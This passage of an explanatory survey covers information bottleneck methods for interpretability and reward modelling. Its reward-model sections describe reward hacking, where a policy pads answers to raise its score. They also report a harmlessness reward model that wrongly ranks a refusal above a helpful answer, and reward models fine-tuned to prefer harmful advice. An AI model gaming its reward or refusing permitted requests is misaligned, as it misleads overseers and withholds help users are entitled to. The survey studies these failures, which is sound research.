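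Later methods extend the idea to models that relate images to text. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) tests whether the model becomes more confident when the method removes supposedly irrelevant features. It reports a score of 42.5, which is 22.3 points above Grad-CAM. *TIB* (2026) adds noise to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and scales the noise according to each pair's estimated uncertainty.

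*Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) instead applies a bottleneck during training and checks whether existing heatmap methods then work better. On photographs of birds and pets, most scores changed by less than 1.5 points. The exception was guided backpropagation on birds, whose average precision rose from 57.8 to 68.9.

### Sentences selected as a rationale

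For text, the explanation can be a rationale, a short part of the document that is enough to support the prediction. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) train two networks together. An explainer takes the whole document and gives each sentence a selection probability, and a predictor receives only the selected sentences. The loss is the prediction error plus a penalty on how far each selection probability departs from a target share π.

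If π is 20% and a document has five sentences, the penalty is 11.6 bits for selecting all of them, 3.6 for selecting exactly one and 1.6 for selecting none. It is zero for selecting each sentence at random with a probability of 20%. The penalty therefore keeps the selection rate near π, which differs from limiting I(X;Z). A full penalty would also include a term for the content of the selected sentences, but Paranjape and colleagues treat that term as constant and drop it, even though it depends on which sentences the explainer selects. They acknowledge that making the selection independent of the document does not necessarily remove information about the document.

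They compared this penalty with a penalty on the number of sentences selected beyond the same quota. The table gives task scores (F1, out of 100) and a measure of overlap with rationales people had marked.

| Task | Score with full text | Score, count penalty | Score, bottleneck | Overlap, count penalty | Overlap, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking facts) | 89.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
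| MultiRC (reading questions) | 66.8 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 21.8 | 24.3 |
| Movies (sentiment of reviews) | 91.0 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 34.4 | 39.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 65.6 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 14.3 | 16.5 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 52.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

The bottleneck did better than the count penalty on every task, probably because its selections stayed closer to the target size. On BoolQ, where the target was 20% of the sentences, the explainer's sampled selections covered 22% with the bottleneck and only 4% with the count penalty. Both methods showed the same share of sentences at test time, but the predictor may have learned from too little text under the count penalty. Adding human rationales for a quarter of the training examples helped much more, raising the FEVER score to 88.8 and the overlap to 66.6. That version replaced the information penalty with a loss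 for matching the human choices.

The predictor cannot use sentences it never receives, which makes the rationale faithful in one sense. But the explainer receives the whole document and can encode its own prediction in which sentences it selects. For example, it could select a harmless opening sentence for every positive review and a harmless closing sentence for every negative one. The predictor would be right every time, but a reader would learn nothing from the rationale. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns that training the two networks together can produce spurious correlations even when the dataset has none.

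*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes the standard approach as maximising I(Z;Y), with extra terms to keep the rationale compact and coherent. A short phrase that predicts the label only in the training data would satisfy both requirements. The sparse prior is also used outside text, as in *TEFM* (2026), which uses one to select features from structured data and typically keeps 5% to 30% of them.

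### Rationales and added text

A model that selects its evidence might ignore misleading text added to a document. Chen, He and colleagues tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022), using Paranjape and colleagues' method and another rationale method. Random words or unrelated Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only about 1 to 2 points for all models, including ordinary ones that read the full text. A stronger attack added a sentence that resembled the relevant text but left the right answer unchanged, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive beer review.

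| Task | Full text, before attack | Full text, after attack | Rationale, before attack | Rationale, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 | 77.9 | 87.8 | 82.6 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 | 63.0 | 65.4 | 63.6 |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 87.2 | 59.1 | 77.1 | 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 | 59.5 | 93.8 | 88.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 | 79.3 | 94.0 | 59.3 |

Chen and colleagues measured robustness by how far a model's score dropped under attack, and by that measure rationales helped on four of five tasks. The scores after the attack were less favourable to rationales. The rationale model scored clearly higher on FEVER and beer reviews, about the same on MultiRC, and lower on SQuAD, where it dropped less but had started 10 points lower.

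The hotel result shows where selection fails. The task was to judge cleanliness, and the added sentence said that a car was dirty or clean. The explainer selected that adjective 98.5% of the time, because the word is strong evidence about cleanliness in ordinary hotel reviews. When the adjectives were "old" and "new" instead, it selected them 50% of the time. The model had learned which words predict the label, but not to check what those words describe. The position of the added sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, the score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence came at the end, and to 40.9 when it came at the beginning.

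Training on human rationales raised scores without the attack but barely changed scores under attack. On SQuAD, the score rose from 77.1 to 86.5 without the attack and stayed at 56.5 under attack. The supervised models selected the right sentence more often, but they also selected the attack sentence more often. Chen and colleagues got a better result by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and training the explainer to skip them, which raised the FEVER score under attack from 82.6 to 87.0. The improvement came from training the explainer on which text was irrelevant, something the information penalty could not do.

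These attacks did not use the model's gradients, and Chen and colleagues expect that strong gradient-based attacks would break all the models. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) found that an attacker can change the selected text even when the prediction stays the same. Adversarial training aimed at the predictions did not significantly reduce this problem.

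### A separate bottleneck for each input

*Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information* (Murphy and Bassett, 2022) uses the Distributed Information Bottleneck, which can also pass on part of the information in an input, whereas a rationale either shows a sentence or hides it. Each input feature has its own noisy encoder, and the penalty is β times the total number of bits that all the encoders let through. The network can combine the features in any way, but only after these bottlenecks. For example, a model of bicycle rentals might keep only whether the hour is a commuting time, which takes at most 1 bit instead of the 4.6 bits needed to identify the hour.

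The researchers change β gradually during a single training run, which shows how many bits each feature receives and how well the model predicts as the total number of bits allowed changes. Murphy and Bassett also applied the method to a Boolean circuit in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems* (2022), where it identified the most informative groups of inputs without an exhaustive search.

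As an example of the allocation in a smaller circuit, suppose A, B and C are fair coins and the output is 1 if A is 1 or if B and C are both 1.

| Inputs kept | Bits about the inputs | Bits about the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.05 |
| A | 1 | 0.55 |
| A and B | 2 | 0.70 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 0.95 |

If the encoders must keep each input whole or drop it, the best choice is A alone when β is between about 0.20 and 0.55, and all three inputs when β is lower. Keeping only A and B is never best. B and C are added together because each is much more useful with the other, so the allocation gives a clue about interactions as well as importance.

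The bit allocation can mislead when features overlap. If a table lists the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the model needs only one column, and the objective doesn't favour either. A feature with zero bits may therefore be highly informative by itself. The bit counts also don't show how the network combines the features after the bottlenecks. They describe a model trained with those bottlenecks, whereas Schulz and colleagues analyse an existing model.

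*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) moves the bottlenecks inside a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as small patches. The patches exchange information through attention, and the bottlenecks limit how much information this exchange can add to the network's running representation.

### Concept models and leakage

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predicts the label from those concepts. Koh and colleagues introduced this design in 2020. A user can read the concepts as reasons and correct any that are wrong. Despite the design's name, the standard training loss rewards each concept unit for predicting its concept but does not limit what other information the unit holds.

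Suppose half the birds in a collection have black wings and half belong to species A, with all four combinations equally common. Black wings then provide no information about whether a bird belongs to species A. The model's value for "black wings" could still be the following.

| Wings | Species | Value for "black wings" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | A | 0.9 |
| Black | B | 0.8 |
| Not black | A | 0.2 |
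| Not black | B | 0.1 |

Rounding these values gives the right concept every time. But the exact value also identifies the species, so it holds 1 bit of information about the label, while the true concept holds none. Researchers call this leakage. If a user sees 0.8 and confirms that the wings are black by setting the value to 1, the information about the species disappears. Setting every bird's value to its true concept would reduce accuracy on the label from 100% to 50%.

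*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures this kind of leakage for each concept as

max(0, [I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y)] / H(Y)),

where Ĉ is the predicted value and C the true concept. The score is 1 in the bird example. Another score measures leakage between concepts, meaning that two predicted concepts share more information than the true ones do. Both depend on estimates of mutual information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found in synthetic experiments that the stability of their own leakage measure depended on the classifier used to estimate it.

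A concept model can also have a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concept-to-label leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept model, 0.108 for a probabilistic one and 0.002 for an energy-based one, from one run of each. The energy-based model scores near zero because it predicts the label from the image, so its concepts don't explain its predictions.

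### Adding an information penalty to concept models

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information that unit j holds about the input beyond its own concept. The penalty pulls the unit towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, with Gaussian noise around those values. This resembles CEB, which pulls the code towards a reference for each label instead of each concept. A user can correct a concept by setting its unit to 3 or −3.

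They tested for leakage by hiding some known attributes from the concept list. The leakage figures below are the share of the uncertainty about hidden, task-related attributes that the representation removes beyond what the true concepts remove. MPI3D contains images of simple objects, CUB of birds and AwA2 of animals.

| Dataset | Leakage, no penalty | Leakage, weak penalty | Leakage, strong penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, weak penalty | Accuracy, strong penalty |
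|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D, the ordinary concept model almost always identified the object's shape correctly, but the listed concepts supported an accuracy of only about 25%. Nearly all of its success came from information that a reader of the concepts would not see. On CIFAR-10, however, even the strong penalty removed very little of this leakage.

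The bird example explains why accuracy falls along with this kind of leakage. The leaked bit removes a full bit of uncertainty about the label, so keeping it improves the objective until the penalty per bit exceeds 1. Any positive penalty should remove leaked detail that is useless for predicting the label. Almudévar and colleagues found this pattern on MPI3D, where leakage of a hidden attribute unrelated to the task fell from 7.4% to zero even with the weak penalty.

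In ordinary concept models, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error. Models with a weak or medium penalty generally gained most from corrections, except on AwA2, where leakage was already low and all the methods performed about equally. The comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect, because only the penalised models had noisy units. Almudévar and colleagues also measured interpretability by scoring how well units match concepts, without asking people to use the models.

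*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises I(X;C), the information that the whole concept layer holds about the input, where C now means the predicted concepts. This penalty can miss leakage between concepts. If the unit for wings also holds the beak's colour, which another unit already holds, the layer's total information does not change, but a separate penalty on each unit would count the colour twice.

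The results on CUB are nevertheless positive. The table shows them for the version that estimates I(X;C) directly. The leakage score measures impurity within individual concepts, and lower is better. "Soft" models pass on the predicted values, while "hard" ones pass on only yes or no. IntCEM is a concept model trained to make use of user corrections.

| Concept model | Accuracy before | Accuracy with penalty | Leakage before | Leakage with penalty |
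|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, trained jointly | 70.8% | 72.6% | 4.69 | 2.00 |
| Hard, trained independently | 64.4% | 69.1% | 3.77 | 3.69 |
| IntCEM | 75.9% | 77.3% | 8.74 | 6.07 |

Accuracy rose most in the hard model, where leakage hardly changed, so less leakage cannot be the whole reason for the gain. The paper concludes that accuracy was "uniformly higher", but on AwA2 the same version changed accuracy by −0.5 to +0.3 points. Corrections became more useful, however. For the soft model, accuracy averaged over different numbers of corrected concept groups rose from 54.4% to 64.6% on CUB and from 84.8% to 92.2% on AwA2.

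It is unclear whether compression caused these improvements. A test of six penalty strengths was inconclusive, and ordinary concept models sometimes compressed the input more than the penalised versions. The paper's explanation is that ordinary models discard useful information and keep the wrong details. That is possible because I(X;C) includes both useful and leaked information, but for the same reason, a lower value does not show that there is less leakage.

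Some researchers think that models shouldn't aim to remove all leakage, because extra information can improve predictions when the listed concepts are incomplete. According to *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage doesn't harm accuracy or corrections if the concept representations are sufficient and localised. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also treats paths around the concepts as a form of leakage. In the bird example, a designer could store the species in a separate unit and leave "black wings" as a plain yes or no, so that correcting the wings would do no damage. Almudévar and colleagues suggest an extra unit of this kind for future work. Users would still have to be told that part of the prediction depends on information outside the named concepts.

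### Description length for sparse autoencoders

Unlike concept models, which need a list of concepts, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their own dictionary, which raises the question of how large it should be. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey argue in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) that rewarding SAEs only for accurate reconstruction and few active entries leads to extremely large dictionaries.

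*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) illustrates the problem with an invented word, "sidewalktree", for a scene with both a sidewalk and a tree. Suppose each object appears in half of all scenes, independently of the other. One dictionary has an entry for each object, and another has an entry for each combination: a tree alone, a sidewalk alone, and both.

| Dictionary | Entries | Average number active | Bits to describe each entry separately | Bits to name the combination |
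|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per object | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One entry per combination | 3 | 0.75 | 2.43 | 2 |

Both dictionaries describe every scene exactly, but the one with combinations is sparser. With 20 independent objects, it would have more than a million entries, with at most one active in any scene. A reader would have to learn all of them to understand the descriptions.

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose judging an SAE by the length of the message needed to communicate an activation at a given accuracy, following the principle of minimum description length (MDL). They call the resulting models MDL-SAEs. They also require that people can understand each feature separately and add up the meanings without checking which other features are active. The table shows why this second requirement matters. If the message names the combination, it takes 2 bits with either dictionary, because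 one description is a reversible recoding of the other. The separate entries have an advantage only when the message describes each entry individually or when the bits needed to send the dictionary also count.

They demonstrated the idea on MNIST. The dictionaries with the best description length had features for substantial line segments of the digits, and dictionaries of whole memorised digits or tiny fragments did worse. Line segments are a sensible compromise, since memorised digits require a large dictionary and fragments require many active entries. MNIST is an easy case, though, because anyone can recognise a pen stroke by eye, and the activations of a language model can't be checked this way.

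Later papers on dictionary learning also use description length. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) adds a penalty for using a dictionary entry at all, and reports better reconstruction of CIFAR-100 images with fewer entries. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets such a loss as the sum of three message lengths, for the reconstruction error, the active coefficients and the dictionary entries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* argues that varied scenes favor separate words, since a vocabulary with only "sidewalktree" needs a clumsy phrase to describe a tree in a field. These papers show continuing interest in the principle, but they are weak evidence that researchers have adopted MDL-SAEs.

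An SAE should describe everything in a layer, whereas the bottleneck keeps only information about the label. In the three-coin example, an SAE that kept only the label coin would have failed. An SAE therefore needs a measure of reconstruction error, usually squared error, which is the kind of distortion function that Tishby and colleagues wanted to avoid. Squared error can give more weight to a large activation that has no effect on the output than to a small one that decides the answer. But an analyst who wants to know whether a cow classifier has encoded grass needs a description of the activations, because a summary that keeps only label information may leave out the grass even if the layer contains it.

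## Tests in language models and reward models

Researchers have tried bottleneck losses on large language models mainly in reward models. A reward model is a language model that scores answers to questions and should give higher scores to answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers first train the reward model on pairs of answers that people have ranked, then train a chatbot, called the policy, to write answers that score highly.

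If people usually ranked the longer answer in a pair higher, the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy can then raise its score by padding its answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. It involves a distribution shift that training creates, because the policy's answers become less like the ones people ranked.

### A bottleneck inside a reward model

An ordinary reward model estimates the probability that people prefer answer w to answer l as σ(R(w) − R(l)), where R is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A difference of 2 between the scores means a probability of 88%. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, added VIB to this design, so that a small network computes the score from a noisy code z of each answer. The loss is

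−log σ(R(z_w) − R(z_l)) + β[KL(p(z|x_w) ‖ r(z)) + KL(p(z|x_l) ‖ r(z))].

The first test of InfoRM was a simulation in which a "gold" model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human judges. Smaller reward models learned from its rankings, and in one version 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong. When a policy was trained with an ordinary reward model, the scores that model gave it kept rising while the gold model's scores eventually fell, as happens in reward hacking. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising.

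In the tests on human rankings, GPT-4 compared the resulting policies' answers. On questions about helpfulness, it preferred the InfoRM policy 54.5% of the time and the ordinary one 12.0%, with ties in the rest. Many engineers limit reward hacking with a KL penalty, which keeps the policy's word probabilities close to those it started with. Against an ordinary reward model combined with this penalty, InfoRM won 49.0% of comparisons and lost 19.5%.

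The accuracy of the reward models themselves is closer to a direct test of robustness, because the first two datasets in the table resemble the training data and the other two do not.

| Test data | Ordinary reward model | InfoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 73.62% | 73.72% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.26% | 72.65% |
| AlpacaEval | 65.38% | 66.63% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 40.63% | 46.87% |

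Equal accuracy on familiar data and higher accuracy on unfamiliar data would be expected from a more robust model. However, none of the comparison models had InfoRM's noise without its compression penalty, so the noise, rather than the penalty, could have caused the gain. The gain on AlpacaEval is also small.

Miao and colleagues attribute the results to the bottleneck filtering out information irrelevant to human preferences. But they also define spurious features as ones that correlate with the rankings, and such features carry information about the label. Whether the bottleneck drops length depends on why length correlates with the rankings. If people prefer detailed answers, and detailed answers happen to be longer, a code that already records the detail can leave out length without losing information about the rankings. If annotators favour long answers even when the extra words add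 nothing, length helps to predict their rankings and a sufficient code has to keep it. As in the examples with shape and colour, the objective cannot identify which of two predictive features people care about.

Policies trained with InfoRM wrote significantly shorter answers on a wide range of datasets. This fits the claim that the reward model relies less on length, but the experiment measured the length of the policies' answers, not how much information about length the reward model's code contained. A reward model that gave less extreme scores to unusual answers could have the same effect.

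An appendix to *InfoRM* gives a theoretical reason to reduce I(X;Z), based on a bound on generalisation error that falls as I(X;Z) falls. The bound compares the training loss with the loss on new samples from the same distribution, so it does not cover the answers a policy produces during reinforcement learning. It also contains the square root of log I(X;Z), which is undefined when I(X;Z) is below 1.

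No method of compressing the reward model can recover what the rankings leave out. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models feedback as a chain in which a person's values lead to a judgement and the judgement leads to a label. Suppose that M possible sets of values are equally likely and that acting on the wrong set always counts as an error. If the feedback can convey at most C bits about the values, the error rate is at least

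1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M.

With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits of feedback, that is 50%. Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome the limit while C and M stay fixed. The condition matters because several independent labels about the same values can together convey more bits than one label.

### The follow-up to InfoRM

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from largely the same group, repeated the comparison with four base models. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred InfoRM without a KL penalty to an ordinary reward model with one. Ties make up the remainder.

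| Base model | Helpfulness, won | Helpfulness, lost | Harmlessness, won | Harmlessness, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4% | 9.9% | 34.9% | 28.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5% | 9.1% | 37.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% | 14.7% | 29.7% | 37.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1% | 12.1% | 25.1% | 27.3% |

InfoRM did much better on helpfulness than a simple limit on how far the policy could move. On harmlessness, it did slightly better with two base models and worse with the other two, so the limit was about as useful there as the bottleneck.

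The follow-up then adds a limit of its own. It records the codes of the policy's answers before reinforcement learning, computes their mean μ and covariance Σ, and penalises later answers by the Mahalanobis distance

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

This measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. If the codes have a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 0.5 along another, a shift of 3 units is a distance of 1 along the first and 6 along the second. The extra penalty turned the Qwen result on harmlessness from a loss into a win, by 33.9% to 27.1%. That improvement came from keeping the policy near familiar answers, as a KL penalty does, rather than from removing more information from the code.

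The same distance can be used to detect reward hacking. In InfoRM's codes, the answers that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking lay far from the others. An ordinary reward model showed no such clear pattern. This detection works only because the compressed code retains what is unusual about those answers. However, a large distance doesn't establish that an answer is bad, since a policy that learned to write much better answers might also produce unusual codes.

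*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* also starts from the information bottleneck. Its method, DIR, targets complex biases, such as those involving answer length, that simple linear correlations miss. The idea has therefore spread beyond the group that introduced InfoRM, but DIR is a new method, not a replication of the earlier results.

### Features before and after the bottleneck

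Liu and Shukla (2026), in *Compression at a Cost*, trained bottlenecked reward models on preference data about safety, then trained SAEs on the representations immediately before and after the bottleneck. They compared the two sets of features at different values of β to see which features survived. Spurious features disappeared completely, but features relevant to safety also became weaker.

Liu and Shukla also ran the models on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher in areas such as conversation, reasoning and safety. The ordinary reward model had a higher mean score than the bottlenecked model with the best β. They conclude that the bottleneck distils safety concepts but produces specialised models that are worse at judging answers in general. The abstract on the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) website calls the loss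 of capability severe but doesn't give its size, so the result is better evidence that capability fell than of how much it fell.

A simple calculation shows how compression can remove some features entirely and only weaken others. Suppose the label consists of two independent scores, each of which depends on one feature of the answer, and all the variables are Gaussian. Let ρ² be the share of a score's variance that its feature explains. The best code then keeps

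½ log₂[(1 − β)ρ² / (β(1 − ρ²))]

bits about a feature if β is below ρ², and nothing about it otherwise.

| β | Bits kept about a strong feature (ρ² = 0.5) | Bits kept about a weak feature (ρ² = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.12 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.1, the weak feature is gone and the strong one has lost about a quarter of the bits it had at β = 0.05. If the strong feature is safety and the weak one is a stylistic quirk, this resembles what Liu and Shukla report. But the formula distinguishes features only by how well they predict the rankings, so safety would disappear first if the quirk were the better predictor.

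In a reward model, however, the label is a single ranking, and the network needs only one score per answer. If the label is one Gaussian score, the best code is a noisy copy of the best linear predictor, for example 0.8 × safety + 0.3 × length. A stronger penalty adds more noise to this sum but doesn't change the ratio of the two weights. An SAE trained before the bottleneck might find separate entries for safety and length, but one trained after it could not, because the two can't be separated from a single number. The dictionary would then have no entry for length, even though the score still rose with length.

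Real reward models are not linear, so this may not be what happened. But the possibility makes a feature's disappearance from an SAE's dictionary weaker evidence than it appears. A more direct test would be to lengthen answers without changing their content and measure how much the score changes at each β.

The result also depends on which features count as spurious. *SAFER* (2025), another SAE study of reward models, shows one way to assign such labels. It selects the entries whose activations differ most between preferred and rejected answers, uses GPT-4o to rate how relevant each is to safety, and keeps those with the highest rating. These labels depend on GPT-4o's interpretation of what each entry responds to. An entry with a low safety rating may still be useful for recognising a correct proof or a clear explanation.

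The theory of sufficiency predicts the lower mean score on RewardBench if the general questions depend on information that the safety rankings do not. Minimal contrastive codes likewise lost features that later tasks needed. Specialisation can also occur without a bottleneck. In an example from *Understanding helpfulness and harmless tension in reward models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026), a reward model for harmlessness ranked a refusal above an informative answer because it treated a request about an email as a violation of privacy. People preferred the informative answer, and a reward model for helpfulness also ranked it higher.

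One way to make a reward model interpretable is to name its features in advance, as concept bottleneck models do for images. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* breaks the reward down into human-annotated concepts and selects the next annotations to request by how much information they are expected to provide.

### Geometric compression in fine-tuned reward models

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) studied compression in the geometric sense. Their reward models score an answer as w·h, where h is the last layer's activation at the end of the answer and w is a fixed direction. They measured the angle between the activations for sound and harmful advice on the same question. A small angle means the model represents the two answers similarly.

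They fine-tuned two strong public reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about medicine or finance, with labels that favoured the harmful answer. In a control experiment, both answers in each pair gave sound medical advice and the labels favoured the more polite one. They then tested the models on 799 pairs from eight domains, including law, sport and home safety. The table shows the results for the model based on Llama. The margin is the harmful answer's score minus the sound answer's score.

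| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answer preferred | Average margin | Angle between the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −37.1 | 27.6° |
| Politeness | 9.5% | −3.0 | about 4° |
| Harmful medical advice | 87.6% | 2.6 | about 3.5° |
| Harmful financial advice | 97.6% | 3.6 | about 3.5° |

The angle shrank by nearly the same amount whether the data were harmful or benign, but only the harmful data reversed the model's preferences. The reversal is visible in the answers' angles to the scoring direction w, where an angle below 90° gives a positive score. Before fine-tuning, sound answers averaged 77.9° and harmful ones 92.8°, a gap of 14.9°. Benign training on politeness reduced the gap to 1.2°, with sound answers still closer to w. After harmful training, the harmful answers were closer by 1.1° to 1.4°.

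The compression came before the reversal. After 10 of the 63 training steps on harmful data, the gap had shrunk by 70%, but the model preferred the harmful answer in at most 8.1% of pairs. Puri and Prakash did not establish that the reversal needs this compression, and results from a language model suggest that it may not. When Llama was fine-tuned on the same data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on ranked pairs without a separate reward model, its preference for harmful answers rose from 24.8% to about 70%, while the angle between the answers grew from 19° to more than 50°.

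These results don't measure I(X;Z), but they are a reason not to treat tight representations as a sign that a reward model has learned the right thing, because models with nearly the same compression made opposite judgements about harmful advice. Their average benchmark scores also differed little. On RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, the models trained on harmful advice scored only about 5 points below the original model's 83.8%.

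The evidence is limited to two reward models from one laboratory, and most configurations had a single training run. The politeness control was also imperfect because its more polite answers tended to be less specific, which may explain why that model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of pairs.

### Pretraining as lossy compression

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text. In *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression*, Conklin and colleagues (2026) describe this pretraining as compressing the preceding text while keeping what predicts the following text. They report that pretrained models approach the information bottleneck's limit. They studied models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that the representations first expand, according to ArXivIQ's summary, *Learning is Forgetting* (2026). Papernotes adds that the representations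 then compress, which resembles the disputed 2017 account of small networks.

Across families of models, a model's closeness to the information bottleneck limit and the information that remains in its representations both predict its performance on a wide range of benchmarks. This correlation does not by itself show that compression causes the performance, because better data or a better training recipe could improve both. A high benchmark score also does not show whether a model resists attacks or whether people can read its features.

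Theory also gives a reason to doubt that compressing text for prediction makes a model ignore irrelevant detail. The theorem about nuisances applies only to variables that are independent of the label, and here the label is the text that follows. Suppose half of all documents contain many spelling mistakes and 90% of documents continue as they began. A one-bit record of the spelling then provides 0.53 bits about the spelling of the next page, so keeping it improves the objective whenever β is below 0.53. Spelling is therefore relevant to predicting the next text, even though someone who asks a medical question with poor spelling wants the same advice as everyone else.

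### Shorter reasoning

Language models often write out intermediate steps before answering, and Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, apply a bottleneck to these steps. The ordinary bottleneck does not fit the problem, because it assumes that the answer depends on the question X only through the code Z. A language model that has written its reasoning Z can still consult the question directly. They therefore maximise

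I(Z;Y|X) − βI(X;Z),

so that the reasoning has to provide information about the answer Y beyond what the question provides.

This repair fails when a mathematics problem has a single right answer. The problem determines the answer, so H(Y|X) is zero, and I(Z;Y|X) is therefore zero for any reasoning, good or bad. Mutual information doesn't measure the work needed to get from a question to its answer, which is why reasoning is needed. In practice, the training rewards correct answers, and this reward provides the signal for good reasoning that the information term can't.

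The compression penalty measures how improbable the reasoning is under a separate, frozen language model. A word with a probability of one half adds 1 bit to the penalty, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits. If every word had the same probability, the penalty would measure only length. With a mild penalty, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 1.5 points in average accuracy on mathematics tests and produced about 24% less text.

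Shorter reasoning is easier to read but may not explain the answer better. The penalty favours predictable wording, but a reader may need a surprising step to check the argument. The model can also take information directly from the question, so its written reasoning need not contain everything that influenced the answer.

### Human categories

People also compress information when they name colours, using a few common words for the many colours they can distinguish. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, found that the colour vocabularies of many languages come close to the bottleneck's limit. If human categories are efficient codes, efficient codes in a neural network might resemble human categories, though this does not follow.

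The inference fails because many codes can be equally efficient. Suppose a language has two words for four equally common shades: light red, dark red, light blue and dark blue. Each word covers two shades, so it always conveys 1 bit about the shade the speaker has in mind. How useful that bit is depends on the target. In one version, the target is the shade someone remembers, which is correct 75% of the time and otherwise the other shade of the same colour. In the other, the target is the exact shade.

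| What the two words distinguish | Bits about the remembered shade | Bits about the exact shade |
|---|---|---|
| Red from blue | 1 | 1 |
| Light from dark | 0.19 | 1 |
| Light red and dark blue from the other two | 0.19 | 1 |

The familiar words "red" and "blue" are clearly the best when the target is the remembered shade, but no better than a pair of words nobody would think of using when the target is the exact shade. The results differ because the remembered shade reflects people's tendency to confuse similar shades.

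The colour-naming analysis also builds human perception into its target by treating similar colours as partly interchangeable. Class labels usually contain no information about perceived similarity, which is why compressed digit classifiers could group the digits arbitrarily. A network might learn more humanlike categories if its target reflected the similarities that people perceive, but that human structure would then come from the designer's choice of target.

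*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares language models' categories with people's. It reports that the models compress more, while people keep finer distinctions of meaning and are less efficient as a result. If that is right, compressing a model's categories further could make them less like human ones.
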